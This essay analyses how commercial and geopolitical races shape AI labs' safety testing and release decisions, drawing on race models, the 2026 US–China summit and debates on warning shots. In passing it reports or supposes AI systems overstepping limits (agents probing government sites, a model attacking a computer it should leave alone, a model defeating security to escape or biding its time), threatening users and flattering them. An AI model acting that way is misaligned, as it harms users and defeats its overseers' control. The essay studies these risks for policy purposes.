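The best-documented case of a rival's timetable affecting safety tests is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Wall Street Journal later reported, citing people familiar with the project, that executives wanted to launch before the conference. According to the report, safety staff had nine days for their assessment and worked 20-hour days. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners. If the newspaper's account is right, competition limited the time available for testing. This doesn't mean the tests missed anything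 a longer assessment would have caught.

By April 2025, The Decoder had cited reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Eight people familiar with the company's testing told the Financial Times that staff and outside groups now had days for evaluations that had once taken months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, but some had less than a week with a later model, o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers had discovered some dangerous abilities only after two months.

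The newspaper's sources linked the change to pressure to stay ahead of rivals, while OpenAI credited more efficient and automated testing. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published a few days after the newspaper's report, said that models were improving more often, sometimes without major new training runs, and that automated tests could keep up.

Both explanations are plausible. A computer can put a thousand questions to a model in an hour, and a small update may not need six months of study. But automation does little to speed up laboratory trials or an expert's weeks-long search for an unusual weakness. OpenAI's explanation also does not account for why it was releasing models so much more often, and competition is one likely reason.

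Companies have also released models before publishing the usual safety document, called a system card or model card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. It told TechCrunch that the first release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in August.

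None of these companies blamed competition. A hurried launch could explain a missing document, but so could poor planning or a narrow reading of what the company had promised. A late model card means that outsiders could not check the test results while people were using the model, though it doesn't prove that the company skipped the tests.

The same caution applies to OpenAI's decision in April 2025 to remove persuasion from the risks covered by its Preparedness Framework. The framework no longer required tests of, for example, whether a model could manipulate people's political views. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and was better handled through usage rules and investigations of misuse. The only link to competition is that the change came when OpenAI had more competitors than in 2023, when it wrote the original framework.

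### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview suggests that competition does not always lead to early release. In April 2026, the company announced that the model was far better at hacking than earlier models and that it would not release it to everyone. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

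Anthropic gave up public sales of its most capable model for about two months. Amodei says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has often sacrificed revenue or part of its commercial lead in this way. A company that cared only about being first would have had little reason to do so.

However, Armstrong and colleagues' race model predicts this kind of restraint from a company with a large lead, and Anthropic seems to have had one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. With that lead, Anthropic could wait two months without much fear of being overtaken. The episode is good evidence that a leading company will sometimes hold back,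 but weaker evidence of what the same company would do with a rival two weeks behind.

It is also hard to know why the wait ended in June. The new safeguards and approaching competitors are both reasonable explanations. Even the timing of rivals' releases would not settle the question, because a company has less reason to wait once a competitor is about to offer an equally good model, whether it cares about safety or only about sales.

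### Can competition raise standards?

Amodei's answer to the race to the bottom is the race to the top, in which one company's safety practices lead its competitors to take more interest in them. He does not mean a race to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. His main example is recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees similar effects with customers and the media.

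There is some evidence for this beyond Amodei's account. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By early 2026, according to GovAI, 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks. The order of events doesn't prove that Anthropic was responsible, since governments were also pressing for such documents, and 16 companies promised to publish them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. But there is direct evidence of companies learning from each other. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its 2025 framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and it credits Meta's framework with helping to inform its criteria for choosing which risks to track.

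Companies can copy each other's weaker standards as easily as stronger ones. GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, without adding the public risk reports that Anthropic introduced at the same time. This may have already happened on a smaller scale. Anthropic broadened its exception for cases where rivals act recklessly in October 2024, and OpenAI added a similar clause six months later, although OpenAI does not say in its documents that it copied the idea.

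Customers have occasionally rewarded restraint. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Axios reported that the department responded by cutting its use of Claude and labelling the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, so the government could still get a capable model. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. Over the following days, Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store download charts. But the dispute was about how a customer could use AI, and downloads may not rise when a company delays a launch to run more tests.

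The practices that have spread most clearly are ones a company can adopt without falling behind, such as publishing a framework or adding a classifier. Anthropic's policy reflects this limit. The company promises a significant effort to match a competitor's better protection if it can do so at similar or lower cost, but says it will not necessarily delay a release to do so. OpenAI at first limited Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos. This could be an example of a more burdensome practice spreading, but the two companies faced similar dangers and may have reached the same answer independently.

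The main objection to the race to the top is that it requires the careful company to stay near the front. Amodei believes that a company in second or third place can still influence others, but that the leader has more influence. He accepts that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Every strong Claude model gives OpenAI and Google a reason to hurry. In Gan's illustrative model, adding a third lab made catastrophe much more likely, so a new lab would have to make the whole industry much safer just to offset the risk it added.

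Amodei thinks that Anthropic has done this and that its record "validates the overall strategy". The claim is very difficult to test because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic. Frameworks and safeguards did spread between companies, but all of them kept speeding up while this happened. Amodei now wants legislation to slow the whole industry, which suggests that he does not expect the race to the top to slow it.

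## Why governments accept riskier releases

Unlike a single company, a government can impose the same safety threshold on every developer in the country, so that none of them falls behind its domestic rivals by being careful. A government also has more reason to worry about accidents, because it has to deal with all the damage on its own territory, while a developer that expects to pay for a tenth of the damage can ignore the rest.

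However, governments also have rivals and leave some of the harm out of their calculations. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States. If a pandemic hit every country equally hard, an American government that considered only its own citizens would ignore about 96% of the deaths.

### What a state gains from speed

One motive is military. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a fear that very advanced AI could find another country's missile submarines, or help build a missile defence that nothing could get through. Either would make that country's nuclear weapons far less useful. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such systems. A government that thinks he is probably right might still hurry, because it would be in serious trouble if he were wrong.

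Economic growth is another reason governments accept riskier releases. Rendall and colleagues quote two researchers, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think AI is likely to bring a century of technological progress in a decade if nobody agrees to slow down. A government that believed this would expect a one-year delay to postpone about ten years' worth of progress at the old rate.

Governments also worry that a rival will set the terms on which everyone else uses the technology. The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan*, from July 2025, proposes exporting American chips, models and technical standards together, partly to keep allies from depending on an adversary's. A country whose hospitals and tax offices rely on one supplier's models can't easily switch to another's, so early suppliers have an advantage.

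### A race between two states

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, adapt Armstrong and colleagues' race model to two states that are building a dangerous military technology. Capability, safety levels and enmity (*e*) work as before. The main change is that luck now plays a part, so a lead only improves the odds:

odds that the leader wins = exp(*m* × lead)

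The lead is the difference between the two states' scores, and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. If *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss. If *m* is very large, even the smallest lead is enough to win, as in the original model.

The simplest case is two states that know they are equally capable and choose the same safety level, *s*. Adding a little safety makes a victory more likely to end well. Each state wins half the time, so this is worth ½ per unit of safety. But the extra safety also lowers the state's chance of winning by *m*/4 per unit, and each victory it gives up costs it *e* × *s*. The gain and the cost balance when:

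½ = (*m*/4) × *e* × *s*

This gives *s* = 2/(*m* × *e*), or full safety if the answer is above 1. With *e* = 0.5:

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance that a lead of 0.2 wins | Safety level of two equal states | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69% | 1 | 0% |
| 8 | 83% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 20 | 98% | 0.2 | 80% |

Two equally matched states can be completely safe if luck matters enough, but they become reckless as small leads count for more. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small leads to matter a lot (high "decisiveness") when a new technology improves on an existing one and progress is predictable, which describes recent AI models fairly well.

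#### When better information helps

When two rival states learn each other's capabilities, both can relax if the gap is large, but both cut safety if it is small. Armstrong and colleagues found that information tends to raise the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this depends on decisiveness. In their example, with *e* = 0.9, open knowledge of both states' capabilities is riskier than secrecy only when *m* is above about 6, where a lead of 0.2 wins 77% of the time. Below that, openness is safer. A state that knows neither state's capability is never more dangerous than one that knows only its own, because it can't tell whether cutting corners would make a difference.

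Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States began a rapid build-up. By 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four, so accurate information might have prevented much of the race. In the case of the Sputnik satellite, accurate information sped up the race. The launch in October 1957 proved that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States put up its own satellite within four months. Both cases show that information changed how fast a state moved, but they are weaker evidence about safety, because Emery-Xu and colleagues don't measure whether the Americans took fewer precautions.

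The basic model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, which doesn't fit AI, since American and Chinese companies both release models. When the loser's carelessness also matters, each state benefits less from its own precautions. If both states' precautions matter equally, *e* = 0.5, and neither state knows its own or the other's capability, the safety level each chooses can fall by a quarter.

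In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a state trailing its rival will use a risky technology if hostility between them is high and it is fairly close behind. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, it holds off unless it catches up.

They also find that safety research can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose a state would use a military AI system only if the chance of disaster were below 10%. If research lowers that chance from 12% to 9%, the state uses the system, and the actual risk rises from zero to 9%. This is more an argument for larger safety improvements or a stricter bar than against the research.

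### The Trinity test

The first nuclear bomb test is the best-known case of a state accepting a very small chance of an unlimited disaster. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller realised that the explosion might set off a fusion reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that he privately urged the US government to delay development for more calculations and tests. Teller's colleagues calculated that such a reaction was very unlikely, but some of the physicists stayed worried until the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945.

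Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the American atomic bomb programme's choice of speed over safety partly to uncertainty about Germany's progress. Albert Einstein, whose 1939 letter to President Roosevelt helped start the programme, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

Fear of Germany explains why the Manhattan Project was rushed, but not why the Trinity test went ahead. Germany had surrendered ten weeks earlier, and Allied investigators had found in late 1944 that it was nowhere near having a bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project when he learned this, but almost everyone else stayed. By then the government wanted the bomb for the war against Japan, and President Truman wanted a result before his talks with Stalin at Potsdam, which began the day after the test.

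The scientists had a serious argument that the test was safe, and they were right. But everyone who made and checked that argument worked for the project, and nobody outside it could have stopped the test.

### The United States and China in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. President Trump responded the next day, accepting that there could be some "guardrails" but giving no details. He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and said he wanted to keep America's lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). A day later, he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" (ABC7 Chicago, 2026, *Trump insists he's not downplaying AI risk*).

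President Xi Jinping then came to Washington for a three-day summit. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting in November, and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese version still uses the term "AI". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

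On 26 September, the day after the White House announced these terms, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes his reason: "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot". According to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he compared the warnings about AI to "hoaxes" about climate change and Russia, and said he would "rather not integrate" with China. Three days later, KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reported that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI.

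The agreement and the remarks conflict less than they seem to. A government gives up very little of its lead by warning another about an accident, but a joint safety threshold could shorten that lead by months. After the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the Soviet nuclear stockpile kept growing for more than 20 years.

The channel is also still vague. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that neither side has said which incidents would be serious enough to report. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The governments also plan to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop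 Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). This could make both countries' models safer, but neither government would learn from it whether the other had paused, and knowing that would make it safer to stop.

### What China and the European Union want

China's official documents combine ambitious targets for AI with control over it. In 2017, the State Council set a goal for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 aim for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These targets are more about using AI widely than about building the most powerful system first, which fits Rendall and colleagues' view that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. But they still put pressure on officials and companies to release products quickly.

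China also already has a kind of release threshold. Under its 2023 rules on generative AI, a company offering the public a service that could influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. The rules mostly concern political content, and they exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public. But they show that the Chinese government will delay a product for its own reasons.

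At the summit, Xi said that AI should always be "under human control" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* used almost the same words in 2023, so Xi's statement is not evidence that the incidents of 2026 changed Chinese policy.

The European Union has the strictest rules for general-purpose models, but it shares some of other governments' motives for accepting riskier releases. The AI Act lists support for innovation among its purposes, alongside the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. It also exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, the area where states have the strongest reason to hurry.

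European leaders also fear that they are already too far behind. In April 2025, the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* proposed up to five "gigafactories", very large computing centres, with €20 billion of investment. That November, the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, though not those for frontier models. By November 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*, the plan had grown to seven gigafactories for about €30 billion. A government that fears falling further behind has little reason to make its own developers wait, but it can restrict American models with less harm to its own industry, because American companies would lose most of the sales.

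### When the regulator is also a customer

The US government is supposed to regulate AI companies, but it also promotes them and buys from them. In its action plan, it promises to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". In July 2025, the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026), Trump wants to leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", with the Justice Department as the main safeguard.

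These roles came into conflict in early 2026, in the dispute over Anthropic's refusal to let the Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department labeled the American company a "supply chain risk," although that label exists to keep out suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

The department had a reasonable point. In a democracy, the elected government normally decides how the armed forces use a lawful technology, and most people would not want a software company to have a veto. But an argument about who should decide doesn't justify treating a refusal as a security threat. Other suppliers could see what might happen to them if they refused. Axios reported that critics of the deal OpenAI announced hours later say it leaves broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens.

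The speed of that deal also shows how the government depends on the industry. The government could replace one careful supplier within a day, so no single company had much power over it. But a safety bar that delayed every supplier would make the military wait too. If the next generation of models failed a safety test, the officials responsible for enforcing the result would work for the same administration as the officials who had ordered the models.

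The Atomic Energy Commission once both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress addressed this conflict in 1974 by voting to split up the commission and give the safety work to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. No American agency has a comparable role for AI.

### Does slowing down hand China the lead?

The main argument against a strict safety threshold is that an authoritarian government would not wait, but would overtake the United States and then use its advantage against everyone else. Some people who want to slow down share this worry. ABC News notes that when Amodei announced his company's slowdown, he also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk".

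The race models suggest a rough way to weigh this. A pause is worthwhile if:

fall in the chance of disaster > *e* × rise in the chance that the rival wins

Suppose a pause makes a Chinese victory two percentage points more likely. If that victory would be half as bad as the disaster (*e* = 0.5), the pause must lower the chance of disaster by more than one point to be worthwhile. If it would be equally bad, the pause must lower that chance by more than two points. People who agree about the technical risk can therefore disagree about the pause if they differ on how bad a Chinese victory would be or how quickly the lead would disappear.

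The size of the lead is the easiest of these to check. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. A six-week halt to all work would use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead. In the race models, a state risks least by being careful when its lead is large, but Trump treats the lead as a reason not to slow down.

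Delaying only the release shortens the lead even less. The developer can continue its research, and Chinese companies can't train their models on the outputs of a model they can't access. The argument about China is therefore much stronger against a pause in training than against a safety threshold for release. It still has some force against a threshold, because the developer loses revenue that would have funded research, and foreign customers may turn to Chinese models in the meantime. The effects of several delays could also add up.

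Theft could end the American lead much faster than any delay. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes a White House memo in which Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged "industrial-scale" theft of American companies' most advanced AI by Chinese organisations. If he is right, requiring better security before training would protect both the public and the lead.

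Supporters of a slowdown also point to export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips and could allow more time for safety work. The US government has not always prioritized its lead over China. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25% of the revenue. The H200 was far better than any chip Nvidia could then legally sell to China. Supporters of the decision argued that the sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Still, it is hard to argue both that the race is too close for a six-week safety delay and that China can safely have better chips.

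An unsafe system also does harm at home. Condon reports that OpenAI's agents had acted in unexpected ways on the websites of American federal agencies, without any involvement from China. If the danger is losing control of the AI, building it first doesn't protect the winner. Rendall and colleagues add that a race makes war more likely and could provoke China into the effort that Americans fear. The last point depends on reading Beijing's intentions correctly, which is difficult, and they could change within a year. Altman, who has as much to lose from Chinese competition as anyone, wrote in September that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness."

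### What changed after the summer of 2026

The incidents changed some of the tools governments use, but there is little sign that they changed what governments want. If governments' priorities had changed, at least one government would probably have made a real sacrifice for safety, such as accepting a compulsory delay or a limit on its own purchases. The American measures of September were a voluntary accord and a channel for warnings, and Trump's rhetoric hardly changed. Xinhua's account of European leaders' first in-depth discussion of AI, in November, was mostly about competitiveness and computing centres.

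The US Federal Trade Commission's inquiries are the best evidence on the other side, because companies can't opt out of them. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported in October that the commission had been investigating possible violations of consumer protection law since that summer. The commission reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the probe could impose significant costs and change how it designs its models.

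The commission's inquiries rely on its existing power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It can punish a company for misleading customers about its safeguards, and a settlement could bind the company's conduct for years. However, it can't require a model to pass a safety test before release, and a company that promised very little would be harder to accuse of deception. The inquiries also fit Trump's stated preference for enforcing existing law over making new rules.

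Only a few months have passed, and legislation usually takes longer. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, found that Congress was divided and inactive in September, and that major safety laws or global cooperation were unlikely until something worse happened.

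## How a warning shot could change a release decision

The hope that something worse would bring stricter rules rests on the assumption that people learn from failures. For a failure to change a release decision, several things have to go right:

1. The failure has to happen while there is still time to act.
2. Someone has to notice it.
3. The people who noticed it have to tell the people who decide.
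4. The people who decide have to blame the right cause.
5. They have to accept that later models could fail in the same way.
6. The extra risk has to outweigh the gain from releasing.

If any step is missed, the release decision stays the same. If each of the first five steps had an 80% chance of succeeding, only about a third of AI failures would reach the sixth.

### How warnings get lost

A warning may come too late because a model that could do the most damage might also know to wait until it could succeed. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they expect any AI disaster people survive to come from a much weaker system than the one they fear. But a warning could still come in time. Developers replace their models often, so a model that expected retraining to change its goals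 might make a clumsy attempt early. A model could also overestimate its chances, since models are much better at some things than others.

Early failures can be easy to dismiss. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened users. It could not carry out the threats, and people joked about them. The essayist Gwern argues that most near misses will look like this, and that a warning shot is therefore "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People can disagree about whether a failure is a sign of danger or a bug that the company will fix next week.

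*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests that a persuasive incident would show a model that is both highly capable and clearly misaligned, such as one caught defeating security measures to escape. But the more capable the model has to be, the later the warning comes.

Even when employees notice a failure, the news may not reach anyone who can delay a release. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, use the term "structural secrecy" for information that gets lost through the ordinary division of work, without anyone having to hide it. For example, a manager might shorten a tester's report so much that the executive who approves the launch reads only one reassuring line. If the company doesn't publish the failure, its rivals can't learn from it.

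Finding the cause of an AI incident can take so long that the public has moved on. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, gives an invented example in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. An AI system that runs intensive care equipment decides that costs and suffering would be lowest if the patients died, and it kills several thousand of them. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, while a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, many people have settled on another explanation. Some who accept the finding argue about end-of-life care instead of AI.

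Real incidents have the same problem on a smaller scale. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that it may be unclear whether to attribute an incident to the AI system or to its user, owner or manufacturer. It cites a database that lists 370 AI incidents for 2025 and attributes 211 of them to malicious actors. When a criminal is involved, a developer can reasonably say that the criminal caused the incident. If so, the incident provides little evidence about misalignment.

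A warning shot is more likely to prompt restraint if one company is clearly in control. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that operators of driverless cars tend to pause soon after a fatal crash, but that no comparable restraint follows the release of deepfake tools, which anonymous users spread. This suggests that a failure is more likely to lead to a pause if the model runs on its developer's own servers than if thousands of other people have copies of its weights.

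People can also mistake having survived a risk for evidence that it was safe to take. Barkett and colleagues take the phrase "normalization of deviance" from research on the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights. Each safe return made the next launch easier to approve, until the people who wanted to wait had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues believe that AI companies are drifting the same way, treating each uneventful release as evidence that the next will be safe. Their evidence about AI is more limited than their evidence about the shuttle, and relies partly on public resignations by safety researchers. They also acknowledge that their historical cases, which they chose because investigators had documented them unusually well, show how such drift works but not how often it ends in disaster.

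### How much one incident should change a developer's mind

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its training method produces dangerous models. If it does, releasing the next model will cause an expected loss of $20 billion. If it doesn't, the release will cause no loss. The overall expected loss is therefore $2 billion. The release is worth $5 billion, so the developer goes ahead.

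Then one of its models attacks a computer that it was supposed to leave alone. The developer judges that such an incident is five times as likely if the training method is dangerous as if it isn't. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the incident is if the danger is real

A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying the odds by five gives 5 to 9, a probability of 5/14, or about 36%. The expected harm rises from 2 to about 7, so the developer now holds back a release worth 5. But if a rival is about to launch and the release is worth 10, the developer still goes ahead.

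The same incident would affect other developers differently, depending on what they believed beforehand:

| Belief before | Belief after | Expected harm before | Expected harm after | Release worth 5 | Release worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 0.2 | 1 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| 10% | 36% | 2 | 7 | Now held back | Goes ahead |
| 20% | 56% | 4 | 11 | Now held back | Now held back |
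| 40% | 77% | 8 | 15 | Already held back | Now held back |

For a release worth 5, the incident changes the decision only if the developer's starting belief was between about 6% and 25%. A developer who started below that range still releases after the incident, and one who started above it was already waiting. Gwern's point about conclusions and facts can therefore hold without anyone being foolish, because two people with different starting beliefs can agree on what happened and how strong the evidence is, and still disagree about whether to release.

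The earlier steps weaken the evidence before it reaches the release decision. If an internal report attributes the attack to an employee's mistake, the developer may decide that the attack was equally likely either way, and its belief stays at 10%. If the developer accepts that its training was at fault but thinks there is only a 50% chance that the next model has the same problem, the expected harm is about 3.6 and the release goes ahead.

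A second, independent incident that was equally strong evidence would raise the belief to 74% and the expected harm to almost 15, enough to stop even the release worth 10. Five reports of the same flaw in the same model would add much less.

This arithmetic assumes managers weigh the danger openly and then choose. Barkett and colleagues think this "amoral calculator" view is usually wrong, and that the people who approved the decisions behind past disasters sincerely believed those decisions were safe. If so, larger fines may not help much, because a manager who sees no danger doesn't expect to pay them. Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies record every safety objection, answer it in writing and pass it to someone who isn't under pressure to launch.

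### Fixing the symptom

After an incident, a developer usually changes something and tests the model again. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI companies can do this without understanding what went wrong. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable cause to damaged wiring. When a model misbehaves, the developer instead retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare. Their example is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users. It was still a problem in August 2025, months after widely reported cases in which it had contributed to psychosis and suicide.

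A successful retest can lead a developer to disregard a warning shot. Suppose the developer in the example retrains its model on the situation that caused the incident. The model would then pass a repeat of the same test 95% of the time even if the training method were still producing dangerous models, and every time if it weren't. A pass is therefore almost no evidence that the method is safe, and should lower the developer's estimate of the probability that it is dangerous only from 36% to 35%. A developer that treats the pass as proof that the problem is fixed will return to its earlier estimate of 10% and release the model.

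A test of a situation that the developer did not use in retraining would be more useful. If a dangerous model passed it only 40% of the time, a pass would lower the developer's belief that the model is dangerous to 18% and the expected harm to 3.6. The developer would then have a good reason to release the model.

A clean record after the fix is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a dangerous training method had a 5% chance of causing a disaster at each release, ten releases without a disaster would lower the estimated probability that the method in use is dangerous from 36% to only about 25%. Even that reduction holds only if the tenth model is no more capable than the first.

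One reader of Elmore's essay was more optimistic about what engineers can learn, and replied that accidents are useful mainly because they give researchers a real failure to study in detail, as air crashes do for investigators. That would be a strong reason to publish details of incidents, but only if researchers can reproduce the failure and work out why it happened.

### Would a disaster bring stricter rules?

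A warning shot could also change decisions through the law. Governments find it much easier to restrict a profitable industry in response to something that has already happened than in response to a forecast. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* (2022), an essay by a pseudonymous writer, makes this argument using the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident as an example. The accident may not have killed anyone, but according to the essay, it led to regulation that made new American plants too expensive to build.

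The writer expects an AI disaster to have a similar effect, because the public would have a large technology company to blame. The writer thinks COVID-19 led to much less change because most people saw it as a natural event.

Orders for new American reactors had already collapsed before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which weakens the nuclear example. Readers of the essay also objected that the rules adopted after the accident did not restrict military uses of nuclear technology, so an AI disaster might lead to limits on what ordinary people can buy while the leading labs carry on. They added that legislators might accidentally ban some useful safety work, and that a frightening demonstration of AI's capabilities could persuade governments to spend more on AI, much as Sputnik set off the space race.

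#### Being ready beforehand

Elmore argues that a disaster does nothing by itself, because the public will accept whichever explanation comes first unless it already knows what such an event would mean. She therefore thinks campaigners should do the same slow work of persuasion whether or not they expect a warning shot, and she objects to people on her own side who hope for one.

One reply was that someone who expects brief periods of intense public attention has somewhat different work to do, because they should have proposals ready to use in them. Some proposals now exist, including Amodei's plan for a power to block releases, but a legislature that adopted such rules in a hurry would still lack agreed tests for loss of control.

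Yudkowsky and Soares agree about preparation, and give the Iraq war as an example. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some American officials had already wanted to do so and now had the opportunity. If politicians were similarly prepared, a minor AI accident could lead to a ban on superintelligence. But the invasion of Iraq also shows that the best-prepared policy can be adopted even if it has little to do with the problem.

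#### The case for expecting little

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that, without preparation, the response to a warning shot would be minimal or even harmful. They imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might then argue that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked a model into helping, the companies might say that the model had been too stupid to notice and that a more intelligent one was needed.

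Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical evidence is COVID-19. Biologists have not settled whether the pandemic began with a laboratory leak. Yudkowsky and Soares think even a small chance that it did should have been enough to end gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Yet in August 2025 they found that this research was continuing largely unrestricted around the world, although they acknowledged that the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it.

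Soares had made the same comparison between gain-of-function research and AI in 2022, in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*. He argued that gain-of-function research is easier for governments to manage because few people have a financial interest in it, while the economic forces behind AI are enormous. If governments couldn't manage it after a pandemic, he thought they were unlikely to manage AI.

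Several readers answered that governments are good at some things and bad at others. Governments have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons and destroyed most chemical weapons. But others pointed out that it is easiest to ban things nobody badly wants, and chemical weapons had little military value for major powers by the time they were destroyed. AI, by contrast, is both profitable and useful to armies.

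COVID-19 is good evidence that an enormous shock can fail to produce an obvious reform. But reform might have followed if investigators had proved that a particular laboratory was responsible. Of the steps above, the one that failed was establishing the cause. It would be easier to show that an AI company was to blame if it had kept good records of its agents' actions.

Soares and Yudkowsky set a very high standard for success, because they want the world to stop building superintelligence. Delaying one model for six weeks is far easier, and a single company's executives can do it without government action. One reply to Soares suggested that a warning shot might matter mainly by convincing AI developers that the risk was real, which would help safety staff get particular methods adopted. Incidents could therefore delay many releases without producing the international halt that Soares and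 Yudkowsky think necessary.

### The "suicide region"

A developer that takes a warning seriously may still feel it has to race. Tan (2026) uses a model first circulated in December 2025 to argue, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, that warning shots will not slow a race to artificial general intelligence unless they change what the competitors stand to win or lose.

Two players each decide whether to release first. Releasing costs *I*. With probability *π*, the AI is safe and the first player wins a prize worth *V*, while the other gets nothing. Otherwise the AI causes a catastrophe that costs each player *D*. The payoffs are:

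releasing first = *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

letting the rival release = −(1 − *π*)*D*

The catastrophe term is the same in both, so it cancels when a player compares them. Releasing first is better whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

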